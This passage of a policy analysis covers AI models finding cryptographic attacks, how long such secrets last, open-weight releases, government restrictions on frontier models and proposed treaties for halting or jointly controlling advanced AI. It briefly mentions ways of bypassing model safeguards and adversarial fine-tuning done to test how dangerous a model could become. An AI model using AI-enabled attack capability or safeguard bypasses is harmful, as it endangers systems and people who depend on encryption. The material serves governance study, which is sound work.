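OpenAI soon faced a similar decision. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so each had reason to look powerful to investors and careful to governments. Their caution is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave if caution were less in their interest.

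Neither company expected to keep such abilities scarce for long. In August they joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had also warned that such attacks might be months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

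### Results that the companies published

By contrast, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, on 28 July. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work took about 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

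Nobody can retract a published attack, but no system in use relied on HAWK, so there was little harm to reverse. Publication also let other cryptographers check the result. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing replacements for its old ones. Green says this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems on which the replacements could be based.

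In October, Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them, and held that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's refutation on 16 October with no human input. At least two companies therefore had the result before the public did. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

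A refutation like this does not necessarily threaten any cipher. A method that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would disprove the hypothesis but would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 unknowns, far too many for any computer. Publishing was therefore normal scientific practice, and neither company needed anyone's consent. But it is hard to predict which mathematical results will be useful for attacks. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's release of more than 300 results from an internal model worried some leading cryptographers for that reason.

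### A leak before the repair

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. In October, security researchers who had audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws to its maintainers. Such flaws are usually kept secret until a fix is ready, but word of these leaked early. PHP released fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would strike before the repairs were in place. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

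By making capable models available, AI companies had given many people the means to look for these flaws, but no company decided when the flaws would become public. Anyone with similar access could have run a similar audit, so the researchers could not have protected the sites for long by staying silent, even without the leak. Website owners could install the fix, but it would not undo any earlier data theft.

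### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The problems that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December were much harder to repair quickly, because some of the affected cryptography is used across the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been in private talks with the US government since the summer. The companies told officials, including some at the National Security Agency (NSA), that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. By this account, they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

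On 2 December the government disclosed that there had been discoveries, without naming the companies or the affected algorithms. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move to the new algorithms quickly.

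Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His statement is useful because it comes from outside the companies, though it rests on information from the same US partner. Whitehouse also said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

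Most people and governments that depend on the affected cryptography had no say in what the companies disclosed. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and a weakness that others have not yet repaired could help it intercept them.

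Secrecy can also fail. In 2017, hackers published a tool for breaking into Windows that the NSA had reportedly developed and used in secret. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

In the December case, word that the companies had found something spread before the official announcements. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings. Even without technical detail, other groups can infer from such hints that a search is worth the expense.

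### How much time restraint buys

When two companies separately make similar discoveries, neither can protect the public by holding back alone. If a third group finds the same weakness and publishes or uses it, the first two companies' restraint no longer matters. Silence from other groups is weak evidence that they haven't found it, since an intelligence agency that had would probably keep quiet and use it.

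Suppose a company keeps a weakness secret, and n other groups would exploit or publish it if they found it. If each group would take m months on average to find it, and their discoveries come at independent random times, the average wait until the first discovery is m/n months. The chance that no group has found it after t months is e^(−nt/m). The following figures assume that m is 24, an invented number.

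| Other groups that would not hold back | Average wait until the first discovery | Chance that none has found it after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 78% |
| 3 | 8 months | 47% |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves roughly six months to finish moving their own systems to the new standards. Other organisations will take longer. According to Martin, Britain still wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, about 49 months after the announcement. Even if only one group were unrestrained, the secret would have a 13 percent chance of lasting that long. An agreement that persuaded seven of the ten groups to hold back would raise the chance of the secret lasting six months from 8 to 47 percent, so reducing the number of unrestrained groups can matter as much as slowing each one down.

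Real discoveries are not fully independent. Groups with equally strong models may find the same thing within weeks of each other, which is consistent with the two refutations in October. Groups without such models may need years. The head start from withholding a weakness may therefore last only until another unrestrained group gets a good enough model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, which would help outsiders judge how long secrecy can last. Suppose each company found four. If three were the same, each company seems able to find about three quarters of the weaknesses, which implies a total of about five. A third company with a similar model would then probably find most of the same ones. If only one was the same, the total would be about 16, and most would still be undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.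 It works poorly if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, because both companies will find the easy ones.

### Should companies keep looking?

OpenAI reportedly held back on research as well as publication. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted any such work limited to people who needed to know about it. OpenAI declined to comment.

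The government may have asked for something similar. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but could not establish whether every company complied. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. The journalist Maura Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December. But DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had made the request.

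One reason to pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. If the companies pause, they make fewer discoveries for spies to steal. A pause also gives defenders time to replace old systems before anyone turns a partial result into a working attack.

Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research that leads to them. She argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the subject, but her argument does not depend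 on it.

Her case is strongest for schemes that few people use yet. The attack on HAWK prevented the adoption of a weak standard, and similar attacks would help in choosing the next one. Her case is weaker for old ciphers that experts already recommend replacing. Finding another weakness in one might show which systems to move first, but often it would just give defenders another reason to replace a cipher they should already be replacing, while giving thieves something new to steal.

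A reasonable compromise would be to keep testing the new standards and let only a few well-protected people work on the old ones. That resembles what the NSA reportedly asked for, but it would give much control to an agency that has its own uses for unrepaired weaknesses. According to Faisal, the Times also reported that the NSA has spent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards. A pause at the companies would therefore not end the research even in the United States, and it would not bind companies or governments elsewhere.

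### Publishing the weights

The clearest irreversible step is to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew its hosted models in June.

Withholding a closed model delays the spread of its abilities only until an open model catches up. In AISI's tests, that delay shortened between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI put the lag for hacking skills at six to seven months, so counting from 7 April, open models would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI found for exploiting flaws, open models might not catch up until May or June 2027, which would give defenders seven more months. Both dates are rough extrapolations.

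Developers of open models also affect how long the wait lasts, but if only one of them delayed, attackers could download a rival's model. As in Commey's model, delay would also hold back some defenders, such as those who cannot afford hosted models or were not invited to a programme like Glasswing.

A developer can at least test a model before giving up control of it. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it described as close in reasoning ability to o4-mini, a hosted model it had released that April. Its researchers had first retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that the copy remained below the company's threshold for high risk. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI made the final decision. OpenAI had also had almost four months to see how people misused o4-mini, while it could still change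 that model's safeguards.

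## Legal and institutional analysis: rules in force and proposed regimes

No treaty required OpenAI to consult other countries before it published gpt-oss-120b, and none would clearly stop Stardust from selling its particles to a willing government. Existing law covers some unilateral acts, but often only after the damage is done or only if the actor's own government chooses to enforce it.

### Law on the climate and the environment

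Under the broadest rule, states must take reasonable care to prevent activities under their control from damaging the environment of other countries, or of areas such as the high seas that belong to no country. This duty is part of customary international law, so it binds even states that have signed no treaty, and it requires them to regulate private companies. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged farms in Washington State. A country that blamed a sunshade for a drought would have a much harder case, because proving the cause might take a century of weather records. The country might also have no court to hear its case, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

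The 1977 ENMOD convention forbids military or other hostile use of environmental modification that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It has 78 parties, including the United States and China. But a government that cools the planet to protect its own harvests can claim a peaceful purpose, even if a neighbour's harvests fail. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, report that lawyers still disagree about where hostile use begins, and some think the convention covers only armed conflict.

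The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has 196 parties. In 2010 they invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and appropriate consideration of the risks. They exempted small, controlled research studies. They have reaffirmed the decision three times, most recently in 2024, but it is not legally binding, and the United States never ratified the convention.

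The London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea, is closer to a working permit system. In 2013, the year after the Haida iron release, its parties adopted an amendment that would allow ocean fertilisation only for genuine research that has a permit. The amendment has not entered into force because too few countries have accepted it, and it would not apply to particles in the stratosphere.

The ozone treaties bind almost every country, including the United States. They require states to act against harmful changes to the ozone layer, and sulphate particles might cause such changes. Ruddigkeit and colleagues conclude that existing treaties already cover most of the harm a sunshade could do, but that the law has "deficits", such as missing members and weak enforcement. Those deficits matter a great deal if the actor is a determined free driver. The United Nations Security Council could call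 a sunshade a threat to peace and impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. All five are among the ten states that Horton and colleagues think could build the aircraft.

In November 2026, a group of legal, social and natural scientists took a stricter view of the law, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They regard precaution as part of the care that states owe one another. Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that nobody can safely get this evidence for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale deployment would show how the particles affect rainfall and ecosystems. They conclude that states should not develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it, though ordinary climate research could continue. They were partly responding to a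 United Nations Environment Programme working paper from May, which found that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change but still favoured research under global oversight.

This argument is stronger against deployment than against research. A small outdoor test cannot prove that a sunshade is safe, but it might reveal that the particles clump together or harm the ozone layer, which opponents would want to know. The legal reading is also disputable. *The ICJ's Caution Regarding Precaution*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, notes that the International Court of Justice said little about precaution in its advisory opinion on climate change, although the opinion may still offer grounds for opposing geoengineering. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) points out that people originally proposed geoengineering as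 a precaution they hoped nobody would need.

The Amsterdam finding is a scholarly argument and binds no one. It also overlaps with the campaign for a non-use agreement. Aarti Gupta, one of its co-authors, co-wrote the paper on treaty coverage and helped make the original case for such an agreement. The campaign's own reply to the UN paper has the same title, *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026).

### Rules for AI

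The AI rules that matter most to a would-be free driver are national or European. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a biological virus would not be covered. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

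Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

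The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis. This law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, but it had never used one so broadly. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, some observers suspected the government was singling the company out.

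OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing system in practice. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

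These events show that one government can restrain a company under its authority within hours, at least if the company runs the model on its own computers. The government may still choose badly or ignore people in other countries. The Commerce order treated foreigners as a risk and gave their governments no say. A government that wanted a powerful model for itself could use the same authority to keep it from everyone else.

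American controls are weaker against publication. US export rules have long exempted most software and technology that is freely available, so the government would need to act before the developer uploaded the file. If the danger is an idea, constitutional protection of free speech also makes it hard to stop publication in advance. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to keep the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper not covered by the order published similar information.

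The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies if they offer their models in the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, though this would not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

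The EU AI Act does not require developers to get permission before release. It also excludes military and national security uses, and research on models not yet on the market. It would therefore do little about a secret government project or a company that used a powerful system only internally.

The general duty not to harm other states might apply to AI, but this is largely untested. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A government that knew a company was about to send AI agents into foreign computers would probably have to try to stop the company. It is much less clear that the duty covers publishing a general-purpose model that strangers might later misuse.

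### Proposals to ban the intervention

Six kinds of proposals would go further than existing law. They settle the same practical questions differently, and some leave a question unsettled.

| Regime | Who decides? | What triggers action? | How does a breach come to light? | What happens to a violator? | Can a non-member defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Each government, through bans at home | Funding, patents, outdoor tests or deployment | Public records and sightings of aircraft | Left open | Yes, if it can withstand opposition |
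| Club of capable states | The members | The members agree to deploy | Members watch one another | It may lose its say | Only if it can deploy or counter alone |
| Supermajority assembly | Countries, by weighted vote | Three quarters of votes to raise the level, one quarter to lower it | Left open | Penalties | Yes, if it can withstand them |
| Verified halt to superintelligence | The United States and China at first | Training above a limit, or forbidden research | Chip tracking, inspections, spying and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Yes, if it can hide or resist attack |
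| National licensing with mutual recognition | National regulators | A model reaches a set level of ability | Tests and audits | Fines, or loss of the licence and foreign markets | Yes, by publishing a model |
| Crisis powers agreed in advance | Governments, with technical institutes | Conditions fixed beforehand | Monitoring and incident reports | Temporary restrictions or a shutdown | Yes, if the powers do not reach it |

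The simplest proposal is a ban. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that began in 2022, asks governments not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or support it in international institutions. Legal Planet's *Should There Be a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023) lists these five demands. The campaign's founding article, *Solar Geoengineering* (2022), argues that today's international system could not govern planetary solar geoengineering fairly and inclusively. *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreements on Solar Geoengineering* starts from the same premise and concludes that governance should prevent both development and use. In 2023 the European Parliament called for global action that included a non-use agreement. *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar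 Geoengineering, reports a similar call for precaution from AMCEN, the conference of African environment ministers.

Critics say that a ban would favor countries that break it. If countries that respect the rules stopped their research, a country that ignored the ban would know more about sunshades than anyone else. The others might be unable to judge its safety claims or work out how to respond. Legal Planet notes that many researchers who doubt that deployment could ever be justified still see a strong case for studying it.

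The campaign can reply that open research also helps violators, who can copy the designs, and that its ban would leave countries free to study and monitor the atmosphere. This reply is convincing if the free driver would have to buy the technology from a company like Stardust, but less so for the United States or China, which could develop a sunshade in secret. Countries without an aircraft industry could still make deployment harder by refusing to host airbases, but they could not stop a superpower with its own bases. In Heyen and colleagues' model, a free driver accepts a moratorium only when others can counter its cooling.

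For AI, the most detailed proposed ban is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models but could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

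The treaty's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the draft's estimates, training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold but would be illegal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because models trained with the same amount of computation get better every year.

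To enforce the limit, the treaty's members would locate the world's AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored buildings. An owner could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed, it would need four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, too slow to be much use to a violator. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If this continued for four years, the same cluster could match the result of that forbidden run in 18 days.

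The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers could report to the treaty's technical body and would get asylum if they needed it. These measures would be an extraordinary intrusion into science, and they might still miss a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the computing limit effective.

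A halt also raises the reward for cheating, because a successful violator would have no competitors. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill the violator too. A government that disagreed would still have a reason to obey, because the draft lets members use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force against a forbidden project, whether or not the country responsible had joined. Scher and colleagues expect a US pause without China to gain about six months, and a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement to last perhaps two years before somebody else caught up.

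The treaty's enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A short-notice inspection requires the agreement of every member of the executive council, and at first these two would be the only members. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and probably also a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the threat of sabotage, as in MAIM. The treaty would still improve on an informal stand-off, because the limits would be explicit and a suspected country would have to explain itself within five days.

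The right to attack also creates a version of the unilateralist's curse. The draft lets any member act on "credible evidence", and the council reviews the attack only afterwards, so the member most likely to mistake a harmless project for a forbidden one decides for all. Requiring a second country's agreement would reduce this danger, but it would also give a real violator more time.

### Proposals to share control

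Governments that do not want a ban could decide jointly how to use the technology. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira, 2013) used climate model results to study which countries would form such a coalition, assuming that the coalition must be powerful enough to deploy against opposition. It found that members have a reason to keep the coalition as small as that requirement allows, because each extra member might want a different temperature. Emissions treaties have the opposite problem of getting enough countries to join.

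The five states that want levels of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 illustrate this, again assuming that an excess is three times as bad as a shortfall. Suppose deployment requires any three of them to act together. The states that want 2, 4 and 10 could form a club and choose level 2, which minimises their combined loss at 2.5. If they admitted the other two states and chose the best level for all five, the level would fall to 1 and the original members' loss would rise to 3.25, so they keep the others out. The total loss for all five is then 4.75, compared with 4.00 at the best level and 24.75 when the state that wants 10 acts alone. If two states were enough, those that want 4 and 10 would form the club and choose level 4, and the total loss for all five would be 8.25.

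A club can thus prevent most of the overshoot while still ignoring people outside it, and the result gets worse as the club needs fewer states. Applying this to AI is an inference. An AI club could be very small, because only a few states and companies can build the most capable models, and its members could keep many of the benefits for themselves.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) discuss an even more concentrated form of joint control, an international monopoly in which one organisation runs the most advanced AI. They think this would need less intrusive monitoring than limiting every country's own development, but would require countries to give up some sovereignty. They find no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The precedent for nuclear weapons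 is non-proliferation combined with norms about use, and the states that already had the weapons kept them.

This history supports the charge that joint control would entrench the powerful. The MIRI treaty is open to the same charge, although its purpose is to stop a technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Under the draft, these two could change the treaty for everybody. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large computing clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Others could still attack it afterwards if they thought it was building superintelligence.

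Scher and colleagues reply that the present course would concentrate power even more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also argue that limiting the number of decision-makers makes it possible to adapt the treaty quickly. These are reasons to prefer two governments to one company, but they don't justify the two keeping their position indefinitely. Other countries could ask for council seats by a fixed date, or for a vote on amendments, as a condition of joining. They have some leverage, because tracking chips under the treaty requires their help. Blomquist and colleagues warn more generally that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that only use it may limit cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers.

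Weitzman's assembly would include everyone, and would need a three-quarters vote to raise the level of cooling and a one-quarter vote to lower it. The difficulty is how to distribute the votes. If they were proportional to population, India and China would together have about 35 percent, enough to block any increase and to lower the level whenever they agreed. The United States, which could deploy a sunshade against strong opposition, would have about 4 percent and little reason to join.

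The assembly could give more votes to countries that pay more or have more power, as the International Monetary Fund does. Some important IMF decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16 percent. Weighted voting might persuade a capable state to join the assembly, but it would bring back the privileges that universal membership was supposed to avoid.

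### Licences and emergency powers

Governments could also license AI models separately and accept one another's licences. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body certify whole countries according to how well they regulate AI. Certified countries would neither sell chips to uncertified countries nor import products that depended on those countries' AI. If a country regulated AI too loosely to be certified, its companies would lose customers in certified countries.

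Without such pressure, the country with the loosest rules could decide for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider national standards promising for governing how people use AI, but less promising where countries are competing to develop it. The threat of losing customers would restrain a company that wants to sell a hosted model, but not somebody who publishes weights for prestige or a government that builds a system for its own armed forces.

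Mutual recognition also spreads mistakes. Aviation authorities routinely rely on the checks of the country where a manufacturer is based, so many of them accepted American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and several other countries grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before the United States did. Regulators could do this because each aircraft still needed permission to fly. If a country wrongly licensed the release of an open-weight model, the others could withdraw their recognition, but people could keep using the model. Licensing therefore suits hosted models better. For open weights, a country might reasonably insist on its own tests or a second country's approval before release.

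Another weakness of licensing is that officials may use secret or changing criteria, as the American interventions of 2026 show. A government could publish its thresholds, give reasons for its decisions and let companies appeal, though it might still have to keep some test results secret. Clear rules would also help foreign governments, since they cannot recognise a licence without knowing what it certifies.

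In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the leading countries will accept binding rules in normal times. They propose preparing for a crisis that might change those countries' minds. Governments would draft treaties in advance, agree on "red lines" and define the conditions that would activate emergency powers. Once a crisis began, they could demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, within limits set by courts and with strict transparency. The national AI security institutes would become technical authorities with formal duties in a crisis. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

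Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The United States led the drafting of an amendment on a group of refrigerant gases years before other countries were ready to accept it, and the finished text helped them agree quickly in 2016. A prepared draft for AI would also let governments settle the triggers before they knew whose company or ally would be the first to set one off.

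An emergency power to shut down systems comes too late if the crisis is the publication of a dangerous model, because people will already have copies. Governments could set an earlier trigger, such as a developer's tests showing that a model has passed a set level of ability, but the regime would then become a form of licensing. Governments might also misuse emergency powers or refuse to give them up, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to limit them.

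Wilkinson and colleagues' own case studies suggest that emergency powers may work better after an accident that frightens everybody than after a deliberate act that some governments support. They find that the 2008 financial crisis led to lasting reforms partly because it hurt all the major powers, institutions already existed and people largely agreed on what had gone wrong. The Covid pandemic led to much less reform, partly because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another. A crisis caused by a free driver would probably be more like the pandemic, because one country or company would be to blame, some people would have wanted the intervention, and the harm would be uneven. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best, and prefer an agreement reached before any crisis.

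### Aircraft, computing clusters and copied files

All these regimes depend on members knowing when someone has broken the rules. A large sunshade is relatively easy to detect because aircraft have to keep flying to maintain it. If observers had only a 20 percent chance of noticing an illegal programme in any month, they would have a 93 percent chance of noticing it within a year, and they could still stop most of the cooling after that. It is harder to establish what a small fleet is for and what damage the particles have caused. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Reframing the Conversation on Climate Intervention and Security* (2026) summarises an article that lists weak monitoring and attribution among the technology's more immediate risks, ahead of speculative fears about weather as a weapon.

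A large computing cluster needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers. Emery-Xu and colleagues see these chokepoints in the supply chain as one of the few features of AI that make it easier to govern. But an inspector who has found a cluster still does not know what it is computing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous access to the chips, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work.

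Inspecting AI systems might reveal the methods or secret software weaknesses that make them valuable, whereas inspectors can count the aircraft at a base without making them less useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a cyber weapon gets almost all its value from secrecy, so even an honest inventory could ruin it. States may therefore refuse inspections even if they have nothing forbidden to hide. Limiting inspections to the amount and type of computing would reveal less but leave more room for cheating.

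Copied model weights are hard to detect because they are not visible like an aircraft and do not need a supply chain like a computing cluster. The published weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick and takes about nine minutes to send over a fast internet connection. If observers had a 20 percent chance of noticing an illegal copy while someone made it, and missed it, they would probably not get another chance to detect it. Inspectors can watch a government dismantle an aircraft or delete a file, but watching the deletion does not tell them whether another copy exists.

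Inspectors can do more before the file spreads, when they can check who has access to the weights, whether the computers that hold them are isolated from the internet, and whether any single employee could copy them. These checks would reveal poor security but not a copy that somebody had already taken. A mathematical attack may have no file to guard, because a researcher can remember the main idea.

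Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, but their draft treaty is designed mainly to control training. If the weights were already public, inspectors would have to watch every computer that could run them.
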